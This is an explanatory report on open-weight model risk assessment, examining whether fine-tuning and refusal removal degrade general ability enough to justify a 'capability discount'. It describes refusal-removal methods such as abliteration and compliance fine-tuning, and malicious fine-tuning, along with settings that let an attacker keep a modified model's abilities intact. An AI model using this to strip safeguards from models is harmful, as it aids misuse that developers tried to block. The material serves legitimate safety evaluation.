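# Narrow fine-tuning, lost general capability, and open-weight risk estimates

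## Open models, their derivatives and the question of lost ability

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Examples include Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Open release lets researchers examine a model closely and lets a hospital or a small firm run it on its own machines. It also lets people retrain the model for purposes its developer tried to block, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards. The developer therefore has to estimate the risk before release, including the risk from altered versions that nobody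 has made yet.

Those altered versions may be weaker than the original model. Training on narrow material can lower a model's performance on things it did well before, since old and new abilities draw on the same parameters. Researchers call this forgetting. If altering a model for misuse also makes it less able, assessors have to decide whether to lower their estimate of the risk from releasing its weights. A capability discount is a reduction in that estimate made because the altered models will probably be weaker than the original.

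The argument for the discount is that many people who misuse open models run altered versions, and if alteration reduces ability, tests on the original overstate what those people's models can do. The argument against it is that attackers don't have to accept a damaged model. They can try a method that does less damage, discard failed attempts, or download a better version that someone else made. Which argument is stronger depends on how large the losses are and how easily people avoid them. Both have to be measured, and the measurements are easy to misread.

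### How a model gets its abilities

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections between simple processing units. The developer first sets the weights by pretraining, which means running the model on billions or trillions of examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over a hundred independent experts. The resulting base model holds a broad stock of information but does not reliably do what a user asks. To address this, the developer uses instruction training, which trains the base model further on curated pairs of instructions and responses (*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, 2025). At around the same stage, the developer usually also teaches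 the model to refuse certain requests.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. Someone who downloads the weights to misuse the model therefore gets the results of expensive pretraining for free and only has to deal with the training that followed.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, and there are two common ways to do it. Supervised training adjusts the weights so that the model's output comes closer to worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. An attacker can use either method to train a model to comply with harmful requests, by supplying examples of compliance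 or by rewarding it.

Fine-tuning methods also differ in how many numbers they train. Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to some of them, which *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) describes as low-rank changes to selected weight matrices. A weight matrix is a grid of numbers with *m* rows and *n* columns. LoRA learns two thin matrices, of sizes *m* by *r* and *r* by *n*, whose product is the change to the grid, with *r* much smaller than *m* and *n* (*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, 2026). For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid and an *r* of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, less than one percent of the nearly 16.8 million that full fine-tuning would train. LoRA therefore needs fewer computing resources, and the two methods may also do different amounts of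 damage to older abilities.

### Three kinds of derivative

A derivative is a model made by retraining, editing or merging the weights of an original model. The original is whatever the developer released, whether or not it had gone through instruction training. Derivatives circulate mostly on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. *Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing which models descend from which, reports that the site listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, 441,895 of them tagged for text generation. Not all of these are derivatives, but a single model can have many. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the site's records to draw family trees, and one of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants over five generations. Many models in these trees are only compressed copies, stored at lower numerical precision to fit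 on smaller machines. Three other kinds of derivative matter more for the capability discount.

Refusal removal changes a model's weights so that it no longer declines requests. The company 10a Labs, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), distinguishes this from switching off outside filters, because it changes behaviour that was trained into the weights. One method is to fine-tune the model on examples of compliance. Another is "abliteration", in which an editor finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing, called a refusal direction, and alters the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. According to *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), publishers advertise abliteration as surgical, meaning that it removes refusal and leaves everything else intact. The claim that no other ability is lost needs testing. Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but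 Better?*, also warn that a published model's name is no evidence that it differs from the original only in a refusal direction, since its maker may have made other changes.

The most ordinary derivatives of open models are those trained further on data from one task or field. This training is called narrow fine-tuning, and the data might cover medical notes, contract law, a programming language or hacking. There is no sharp line between harmless and harmful versions, because a model can pick up dangerous skills as a by-product of training for general science or defensive security work.

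A merge combines the weights of two or more related models without further training. It is the only kind of derivative with more than one parent, so Laufer and colleagues' family trees are not strictly trees where they include merges. 10a Labs describes people blending a refusal-removed model with others to add abilities such as reasoning. A merge can therefore restore lost ability, if the blending works.

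Removing refusals changes a model's willingness, while training it in a field changes its skill. Willingness here means only how often the model complies. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of how people might misuse gpt-oss, treats anti-refusal training and domain-specific capability training as separate threats. The two plausibly differ in how much they damage general ability. Removing refusals adds no new knowledge, so a small change to the weights might be enough, whereas training in a field has to fit new material into weights that already serve other purposes. The two changes can also occur together, because fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals and an attacker can make both changes deliberately. A study that finds little damage from refusal removal therefore doesn't show how much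 damage to expect in a model that has also gone through months of specialised training.

### Refusals and wrong answers

Most tests of ability give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. On a 100-question test about troubleshooting laboratory work with dangerous microbes, model A, which declines every question, and model B, which answers every question incorrectly, would both score zero. For a company that offers the models through its own website, the two scores are about equally reassuring. For open weights they are very different, because model A might answer 70 questions correctly once its refusals are removed, while model B would still score zero.

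Now suppose that model A could have answered 80 of the questions correctly before it was altered, if it had not refused. After refusal removal, it now answers ten fewer correctly than it could have, but its test score rises from 0 to 70, so the score does not reveal the loss. A tester needs some measure of what model A could do before the change to detect it, such as its results on harmless questions of the same difficulty.

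Wallace and colleagues record a score of 0.0 for the released gpt-oss on one free-response biology test because the model refused to comply. Any later rise from that score mixes compliance with ability, and only further evidence can separate the two.

There are several ways to separate a model's ability from its compliance. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines effective dangerous capability as accuracy multiplied by compliance rate, with accuracy measured on questions that models rarely refuse and compliance on a separate set of openly dangerous requests. Model A in the example goes from 0.80 × 0 = 0 to 0.70 × 1 = 0.70. Reporting both factors shows that accuracy fell slightly while compliance rose from 0 to 1, which the product alone would not show. The measure is a proxy, as its designers accept, because a model's accuracy on harmless multiple-choice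 questions may not carry over to the dangerous requests.

Another approach is to change the scoring rule. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026), a comparison of persuasion tests, calculates the results twice, once with refusals counted as zeros, which describes the model as deployed, and once with refusals excluded, which describes it when it complies. For open weights, the second result is usually closer to what an assessor wants. But if a model refuses nearly everything, few answers are left to score, and those may be on the mildest questions.

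Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FUSE* that knowledge scores alone overstate risk, because a model may hold hazardous facts and still refuse to share them. They also argue that refusal rates alone understate risk, because a model that refuses most requests may give dangerous help on the rest. Both claims assume an attacker who can only query the model, not change its weights. Open weights weaken the first claim, because if refusals are easy to remove, they no longer make a knowledge score overstate the risk. The released model's refusal rate is then of very little use to an assessor.

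A fully compliant model can score zero on a task without having lost ability. Zabihi and Pelaseyed, who study AI agents on security tasks, point out that an attempt can fail because of weak reasoning, but also because of a faulty tool, a time limit or an answer that the agent never submitted.

Drops in capability are also easy to misread because the research reports them both in percentage points and in relative percent, often with the same "%" sign. Model A's fall from 80 right answers in 100 to 70 is a drop of ten percentage points, or 12.5 percent of its starting score. Zabihi and Pelaseyed give differences in percentage points. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses relative percent for what amounts to a capability floor, a rule that an altered model counts as a successful attack only if it keeps a set share of its general ability. The paper includes this rule because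 a model can look harmful by its readiness to comply while being too badly damaged to help anyone do harm. The limit in its main comparison is a relative drop of 10 percent on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. From a starting score of 80, that allows a fall to 72, so model A at 70 would not count. Under a limit of ten percentage points, it would have just qualified.

### The typical derivative and the best one

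Evidence about lost ability can bear on two quantities, the ability of a typical derivative and the ability of the best derivative an attacker could make. Suppose someone tests a hundred altered versions of the same model and finds that 99 have lost ten points and one has lost nothing. The typical derivative is clearly weaker than the original, but the best one is just as good. An assessor could cite the first result to justify a capability discount or the second to reject one.

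Tse and colleagues want developers to consider the whole distribution of possible variants, and say the assessment has to track the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible. Their framework lists four kinds of actor: ordinary users who leave the weights alone and rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and well-resourced actors who match the model's developer in expertise, data and computing power. The upper envelope matters because people share models. A professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download without having the team's skills. On this view, the risk depends mostly on the best derivative, even if 99 others are poor.

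That seems right for rare and severe harms, where an attacker has good reason to look for the best model available. It is less clearly right for everyday misuse. Someone who wants to write scam messages will probably use whatever is popular and easy to run, and may be unable to tell a damaged model from a sound one. For such harms, the typical derivative could be the better guide to risk.

The best performance an adversary can get from an open model also depends on the adversary's resources. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could give it substantial extra training. A hobbyist with one graphics card can achieve less, at least until someone with more money publishes a model the hobbyist can use.

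The typical derivative is much easier to measure than the best one. A researcher can test a sample of published models against their originals and report an average with a margin of error. The best derivative may not exist yet, so an assessor has to try to build it through worst-case fine-tuning, which means training the model as a capable attacker would (OpenAI calls its version malicious fine-tuning). A strong result proves that a derivative at least that capable is possible, but a weak one may only mean that the assessor did not try hard enough or chose the wrong method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this kind of analysis as necessary for open weights but acknowledges that it remains unclear how to do it rigorously. Casper and colleagues list the choice of which modifications to test as an open problem.

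The best derivative need not be weaker than the original. An attacker who trains a model in one field hopes to make it better there, and if that works, lowering the risk estimate for that field to account for lost ability would make the estimate less accurate. Whether losses elsewhere matter depends on which abilities are lost. A derivative that has improved in virology but can no longer use French is no less useful to someone planning an outbreak, but one that has lost the ability to plan long tasks or operate software could be less useful even in virology.

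## Why narrow training can damage other abilities

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on 17 addition facts involving the number one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1. Once it answered all of them correctly, they trained it on 17 facts involving the number two. After one round of this training, it could no longer answer the old questions. They called this catastrophic interference. In another experiment, their network learned two lists of paired items when they trained it on both together, but lost the older list when they trained it on one after the other. Training only on new material doesn't correct a network when its old answers go wrong.

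Language models also learn narrow material after broad material, but they rarely collapse like this. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) examined almost 30 combinations of model and training method and found far less forgetting than earlier research on sequential training had suggested. The mechanism is the same, though, and it helps explain why some derivatives lose a lot of general capability and others lose almost none.

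### How an update reaches old abilities

Many of the weights a model uses to write Python also affect how it answers history questions. In fine-tuning, the training program calculates the model's loss on new examples, which is higher when its predictions are worse. It works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the move. This calculation uses only the new examples, but the old tasks depend on the same weights, so the model's performance on them changes too.

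A standard approximation gives the size of that change. Let θ be the list of all the model's weights, Δθ the total change that fine-tuning makes to them, and L the loss on the old tasks. Then:

L(θ + Δθ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔθ + ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

Here g is the gradient, the list of slopes of L with respect to each weight before fine-tuning. The term gᵀΔθ multiplies each slope by the change in that weight and adds up the results. H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that shows how quickly the slopes change as the weights move. The last term therefore measures how sharply the old loss curves upward along the path fine-tuning took.

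*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) drops the gradient term because long training leaves a model near a minimum of L, where the slopes are close to zero. Only the curvature term remains, and it cannot be negative at a minimum of L. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes this term as ½‖Δθ‖²κ, half the squared distance moved times the curvature κ in the direction of the move. A long move in a direction of low curvature can therefore raise L less than a short move in a direction of high curvature.

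The gradient is near zero only for the old tasks taken together. A model may have minimized its loss on its training data as a whole and still have room to improve at algebra. Fine-tuning it on physics could then improve its algebra, so old abilities don't always suffer.

An example model has two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0, where the gradient of the old loss is zero. H has 10 and 0.4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the old loss rises by 5*a*² + 0.2*b*² and is much more sensitive to *a* than to *b*. The new task's loss is (*a* + *b* − 1)², which is lowest when *a* + *b* = 1. Both weights affect this loss equally, so training moves them equally and ends at *a* = *b* = 0.5, where the old loss has risen by 1.3. The model would have learned the new task just as well at *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, where the old loss rises by only 0.2, even though its weights would have moved further.

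### Learning rate, training length and old data

In the example, stopping halfway at *a* = *b* = 0.25 removes three quarters of the new task's loss and does a quarter of the damage, so the last quarter of the gain causes three quarters of the damage. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. A run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches of examples scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task than the most aggressive run, but 9.27 points higher on a set of older abilities.

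A lower learning rate helps preserve general abilities even when training continues until the new task is learned equally well. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each and compared runs that had reached the same loss on the new data. The runs with higher learning rates did worse on general tests. They propose that doubling the step size roughly doubles the drift in the model's internal representations but less than doubles the improvement on the new task, so larger steps cause more drift for the same improvement.

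Longer training should also do more damage, because it usually moves the weights further, and Biderman and colleagues found that forgetting tended to worsen with training time. But the learning rate seems to matter more. Joshi and colleagues saw severe forgetting begin early in their aggressive runs, so cutting those runs short would not have prevented it.

The most direct remedy is to train on a mixture of old and new data. In the two-weight example, adding the old loss to the new one moves the solution to about *a* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.81. The old loss then rises by about 0.14 instead of 1.3, and a new-task loss of 0.03 remains.

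An attacker won't usually have the developer's pretraining data, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had a small Llama model generate text from only a start-of-text marker. They trained the model to write code for designing computer chips while penalising any change in its predictions on the generated text. This almost entirely prevented losses on general knowledge tests. The penalty matters because ordinary training on another developer's pretraining data made forgetting worse. Marek and colleagues also found that low learning rates reduce forgetting but need many more steps, while mixing in old data allows fast training without the damage.

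None of this requires unusual skill. Joshi and colleagues tried a simple search that tested four combinations of settings per task instead of 21, and on two of three tasks it found a combination as good as the full search's. The attacker does have to test the model's older abilities as well as the new one, because the run with the best new-task score can produce a badly damaged model.

How much ability a model loses in fine-tuning also depends on how it was pretrained. Watts and colleagues pretrained small models with a method that favours flat minima of the loss, then fine-tuned them on code. Their loss on the pretraining data rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for conventionally trained models that had learned the code equally well. Fine-tuning can therefore damage one model more easily than another with similar test scores, and a drop in ability measured in one model family may not predict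 the drop in another.

### Low-rank updates

LoRA's low-rank additions limit the directions in which a model's weights can change. Whether this protects old abilities depends on which directions remain. In the two-weight example, training only *b* would raise the old loss by 0.2, while training only *a* would raise it by 5.

A 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues established LoRA's reputation for protecting old abilities. After long further training on code, their fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 on general tests and their LoRA model scored 0.617. After training on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.613 for full fine-tuning and 0.616 for LoRA.

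Later comparisons disagree, largely because they differ in how they account for the amount learned. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tested the small, older model BERT, average forgetting was 19.9 percent with full fine-tuning and 0.6 percent with LoRA. But average final accuracy was also lower with LoRA, at 59.5 percent compared with 64.5 percent for full fine-tuning, so LoRA may have reduced forgetting partly by learning less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, although it forgot more at high learning rates. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the methods at matched amounts of learning in a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model and found no benefit from LoRA. On medical questions, full fine-tuning lost 46.5 percent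 of the answers the model had previously got right, and LoRA lost 50.4 percent. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also found that the two methods caused similar amounts of forgetting.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, best explain the disagreement. When they gave each method the single learning rate that was best for the new task, as Biderman and colleagues had, they reproduced the older result. When they tried a range of learning rates, every LoRA model had a fully fine-tuned counterpart that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. They tested only GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, both old models, so the ranking could differ for other models. Still, an assessor can't infer from the fine-tuning method alone that a LoRA derivative kept its general ability or that a fully fine-tuned one lost it.

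### Reinforcement learning and movement in outputs

Supervised training pushes a model towards answers that someone else wrote, whereas reinforcement learning uses answers the model already produces. Suppose a model solves a type of puzzle by method A in 60 percent of attempts, solves it by method B in 30 percent, and fails in the other 10 percent. Rewarding success can remove the failures and leave A twice as common as B. Training on worked examples that all use B teaches the model to abandon A, and that switch changes its behaviour a great deal without raising its success rate.

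In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether this difference affects forgetting. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using reinforcement learning and supervised training with many settings for each. Both methods reached similar scores on the new tasks, but supervised training substantially lowered scores on older tests, while reinforcement learning left them nearly unchanged.

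They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on prompts from the new task:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(*y*) log[π₀(*y*)/π(*y*)]

Here π₀(*y*) and π(*y*) are the probabilities that the original and the fine-tuned model assign to an output *y*, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as the fine-tuned model assigns less probability to outputs that were likely under the original. A curve based on the divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-classification task and 71 percent in the language models.

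In the toy task, any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit, so Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the set of correct labels closest to the model's existing outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore came from its tendency to stay close to the original outputs. Supervised training can do the same with suitable data.

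Measures of weight change predicted forgetting much less well. Even a measure that scaled each change by the weight's estimated importance to the old task, which approximates the curvature term in the earlier formula, explained only 58 percent of the variation in forgetting in the toy task. The formula explains well why forgetting happens, but it holds only for small weight changes, and an assessor could not use it to calculate from a particular derivative model's weights how much capability the model has lost.

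Joshi and colleagues' results weaken the case that reinforcement learning gives special protection against forgetting. In one case where earlier researchers had reported severe forgetting from supervised training, Joshi's group found training settings that matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. They also compared supervised training with self-distillation, which, like reinforcement learning, trains the model on its own outputs. With well-chosen settings, supervised training did about as well as self-distillation in science and tool use. On bar examination questions it gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on older abilities, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Training on the model's own outputs seems to make damage easier to avoid, and on some tasks it may still give a better result. The link to KL divergence may still hold, because gentle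 supervised training may also keep the model's outputs close to the original's.

Harmon and colleagues found that forgetting in published reasoning models was similar enough under the two methods that they did not report the methods separately. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) found in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* that reinforcement learning could also lower performance on unfamiliar tasks when the starting model was too weak at the new task to earn useful rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the largest models and cannot yet explain why a shift in outputs on one task disrupts others.

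### Erased and suppressed abilities

A test score can fall because an ability has been erased, meaning the weights no longer contain what the model needs to perform the task. The ability may also be suppressed, meaning the weights still contain what the model needs but ordinary prompts don't bring it out. One common form of suppression is over-specialisation to a format. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained heavily on code might answer a question about a US president and then continue with program code, sometimes with the answer inside the code. Showing the model a few examples of the expected format reduced the problem.

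Over-fitting is a different problem, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it gets worse at unseen questions from the same task. Jin, Luan and colleagues ruled this out in a card game where the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. To test whether the model had learned general arithmetic, the researchers counted them as 11, 12 and 13. The model mastered the answer format early, and its scores under the changed rules rose and then fell. Its scores on unseen hands under the original rules improved throughout, so it had become over-specialised in those rules without over-fitting.

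The clearest evidence for erasure comes from very small models. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-weight model on 100 billion tokens (pieces of text), which nearly filled its capacity to store information. It could then learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with a penalty for changing its old predictions. Small open models trained for a very long time may also come close to their capacity. Limited capacity can't explain every loss, since Joshi and colleagues saw severe forgetting in a 14-billion-weight model under some settings but not others.

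Their results also give some reason to suspect suppression, because most of the losses appeared in tests where the model had to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution, while multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable. But the tests covered different abilities, so Joshi and colleagues don't draw a conclusion and suggest testing the same ability in both forms. Two of their nine categories measured resistance to harmful requests. A lower score in these categories counts as forgetting in their average, but it makes the model more useful to an attacker.

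A tester can check whether an ability was suppressed or erased by leaving the derivative's weights alone and changing the prompt, for example by adding worked examples on unrelated questions. If the old score returns, the ability was still there. A score that stays low is weaker evidence of erasure, because the tester may not have found the right prompt. Brief retraining is another check, provided that the training material doesn't contain the answers and that a similar model which never had the ability gets the same training. Much faster improvement in the derivative would suggest that its weights had kept most of what it needed. Repairs that use the original model's weights can't distinguish suppression from erasure. Abro and Tahir (2026) reversed much of the damage this way in *Spectral Unforgetting*, but the recovered ability may have come from the original.

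An attacker may be able to recover a suppressed ability with a better prompt or a short training run, but would have to teach the model an erased ability again, and the data for a rare and dangerous skill may be hard to get. The attacker still has the original model, though, and can fine-tune it again with gentler settings, or use it for general work and the fine-tuned version for the specialised part.

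## Controlled experiments on ordinary specialisation

Most specialised models have harmless purposes, such as writing code or answering medical questions, and anyone can compare an open-weight one with the model it was fine-tuned from. Researchers who have done this report losses ranging from almost nothing to most of the original model's abilities. This variation partly reflects real differences in how much the models lost, but the choice of test also contributes to it.

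### Counting forgotten questions

Harmon and colleagues, who found far less forgetting than earlier researchers had, compared the models question by question because average scores can hide losses. A model that loses five answers and learns five others keeps the same average, even though anyone who needed one of the lost answers is worse off. A question counts as forgotten if the original model answered it correctly and the derivative gets it wrong. A change from wrong to right is a gain, which they call backward transfer.

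Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly before training and 70 afterwards. The ten-point drop could come from getting 15 questions newly wrong and 5 newly right, in which case the model has forgotten 15 percent of the questions.

Some of those changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among the *k* options. If *a* is the share of correct answers before training and *b* the share afterwards, they estimate the forgetting that luck alone would produce as:

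F(chance) = (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *b*)

The first part is the share of questions that the original model got right by guessing. With four options, three guesses in four are wrong, so 20 wrong answers in 100 imply about 6.7 lucky ones. The second part is the share of questions answered wrong after training, here 30 percent. The product of the two is 2 percent, and subtracting it lowers the forgetting from 15 percent to 13. Luck produces the same number of false gains, so the real gains fall from 5 percent to 3.

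This correction is probably too small. It assumes that each lucky answer has a 30 percent chance of turning wrong, the error rate over all questions. But if the model had to guess at a question before training, it will often have to guess again, and that guess has a 75 percent chance of being wrong. Luck could then explain 5 of the 15 forgotten questions instead of 2. Harmon and colleagues also had the models generate answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would appear to forget a little. INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights that they suspect its training barely changed, gives a rough idea of how much. It forgot 1.3 percent of the questions and gained 1.4 percent, so differences of a point or two mean little.

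### Specialists in coding and mathematics

Harmon and colleagues used twelve public tests, most of them multiple-choice, covering nearly 100 subjects and skills. The table gives some of their results as percentages of all questions, corrected for guessing. The last column is their estimate of the share that the original model answered correctly without guessing, which is also the upper limit on forgetting in the derivative.

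| Derivative | Weights (billions) | Forgotten | Gained | Known before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 14 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 32 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 7 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 60.4 |
| s1.1 (reasoning, little data) | 7 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 62.1 |
| s1.1 (reasoning, little data) | 32 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 74.3 |
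| Nemotron (code reasoning, much data) | 7 | 17.7 | 6.7 | 62.4 |
| Nemotron (code reasoning, much data) | 14 | 14.9 | 5.8 | 72.1 |
| OpenMath2 (mathematics, much data) | 8 | 28.8 | 4.2 | 54.5 |

The Coder and Math models are general Qwen2.5 models further pretrained on large collections of text from one field. Harmon and colleagues describe the forgetting in this group as low to moderate. The coding models' average scores show a net loss of only 1.3 to 3.8 points. The number of forgotten questions hardly changes with model size, but the larger models had more knowledge to begin with. As a share of the original model's knowledge, forgetting therefore falls from about 13 percent in the smallest coding model to 9 percent in the largest. The mathematics model did worse, with 20 percent forgetting on liberal arts questions and more forgetting than gains even on multiple-choice mathematics.

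The other models in the table were trained on worked solutions to problems. Those trained on little data gained more than they forgot, and the larger model forgot about half as much as the smaller one. Results for those trained on a lot of data varied widely. OpenMath2 forgot more than half of the original model's knowledge, while OpenThinker3, a 7-billion-weight model trained on a broader mix of subjects, forgot 8.4 percent and gained 9.7 percent. Harmon and colleagues suspect that breadth helps, but they found no single factor that explained the pattern. Such a factor is hard to isolate in their design because different developers had trained the models for their own purposes, so the amount of data, its content and the training settings all varied at once.

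Some of the heaviest forgetting may reflect answers in the wrong format rather than lost knowledge. Like the Coder models, the Nemotron models sometimes put their answers inside program code, and they sometimes answered with a number when the test required an option's letter.

### Following instructions

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger loss. Across 19 fine-tuned models, general capability scores were on average 33.2 percentage points lower than those of the original models. Sixteen of the fine-tuned models were popular mathematics and coding models from Hugging Face, and the researchers trained the other three to estimate the nutritional content of meals.

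Four of Tang and colleagues' eight mathematics models (s1.1-32B, LIMO, OpenThinker2-32B and OpenThinker3-7B) also appear in Harmon and colleagues' study, where they forgot between 2.6 and 8.4 percent of the questions and gained more than they forgot. The choice of models therefore can't explain most of the gap between the two studies' results, though the difference in their tests can.

Harmon and colleagues mostly tested models' knowledge and reasoning, whereas Tang and colleagues mostly tested whether models follow instructions. One of their tests, IFEval, consists of requests with checkable requirements, such as a length limit or a required format. The mathematics models' score on it fell from 71.3 to 52.7, and the coding models' score fell from 75.0 to 45.1. Another test adds such requirements to mathematics problems. The derivatives solved 65.0 percent of the problems, compared with 40.6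 percent for their originals, but their score for meeting the added requirements fell from 50.1 to 21.3. In one case, the derivative solved the problem correctly but failed the requirement to answer entirely in lower case, because it used capital letters, including an *R* for the remainder.

MGSM contains school mathematics problems in ten languages, but Tang and colleagues scored only whether the model introduced its answer with the word for "answer" in the right language. The score fell from 90.6 to 50.2, but this drop does not show whether the models became worse at solving problems in those languages.

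The largest losses came from the nutrition models, which had made ten passes through 40,000 English meal descriptions. When a meal was described in another language, the originals replied in that language 77.3 percent of the time and the derivatives 1.9 percent. The originals also recognised 98.8 percent of requests unrelated to food, compared with 22.6 percent for the derivatives. But Tang and colleagues put these requests into the same prompt template they had used in training, where the response was always a nutrition estimate in English. Training had strongly conditioned the models to respond to that template in this way, and they might have behaved quite differently with another prompt. The figure of 33.2 is a plain average of eleven results, and without these two it would be 23.7.

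Formatting doesn't explain all of the remaining losses. The coding models also lost 23.6 points on English reading comprehension, 14.8 on French reading comprehension and 33.7 on conversational questions about a text. Another language model graded these answers, so an unusual format should have mattered less. The smallest of the eleven losses, 11.1 points, was on yes-or-no questions about actions and planning. This loss would probably matter most to an attacker who wants help with a long task.

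### Small models and old data

A very small model can lose almost all of its measured ability at one task when it is fine-tuned on another. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, Reynolds (2025) trained Flan-T5-Base, which has 250 million weights, to solve simple linear equations. Its accuracy on equations rose from 3.1 to 12.0 percent. Its accuracy on language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) fell from 81.0 to 16.5 percent, mostly in the first 1,000 of about 4,600 training steps.

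A model that had lost the ability but still chose one of the three labels should score about 33 percent, the same as random guessing. A score of 16.5 percent suggests that many of the model's outputs were not valid labels. After three passes through nearly 400,000 equations, it may have answered with numbers.

Reynolds then mixed language inference examples into the training. With equal amounts of both, the model again reached 12.0 percent on equations and scored 86.2 percent on language inference. With one part language inference to fifteen parts mathematics, it scored 11.7 and 83.8 percent. The mixed runs took longer because they still covered all the mathematics. Both language inference scores are higher than the original 81.0 because the added examples came from the same dataset as the test. The experiment shows that training on a task preserves performance on it, but not whether it protects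 abilities missing from the mixture. Each result comes from a single run.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, mixed in general web text instead, which is a better test of broad protection. They trained models of five sizes, from 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on twelve kinds of text. Their measure of forgetting was the rise in the model's loss on its pretraining data, which they found to follow this formula:

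rise in loss = *A* × *D*^β / ((1 + *Bp*) × *N*)^α + *E*

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* the amount of new data in tokens and *p* the share of pretraining data in the mixture. The other letters are constants that differ for each kind of text. For computer code, α is 0.61, β is 0.33 and *B* is 1,512. Ten times as much new data therefore roughly doubles the main term, and ten times as many weights cut it to about a quarter. If pretraining data makes up 1 percent of the mixture, the term falls by a factor of more than five, about as much as if the model had 16 times as many weights. The constants come from models much smaller than today's open models, so the formula is a weak guide to the size of their losses.

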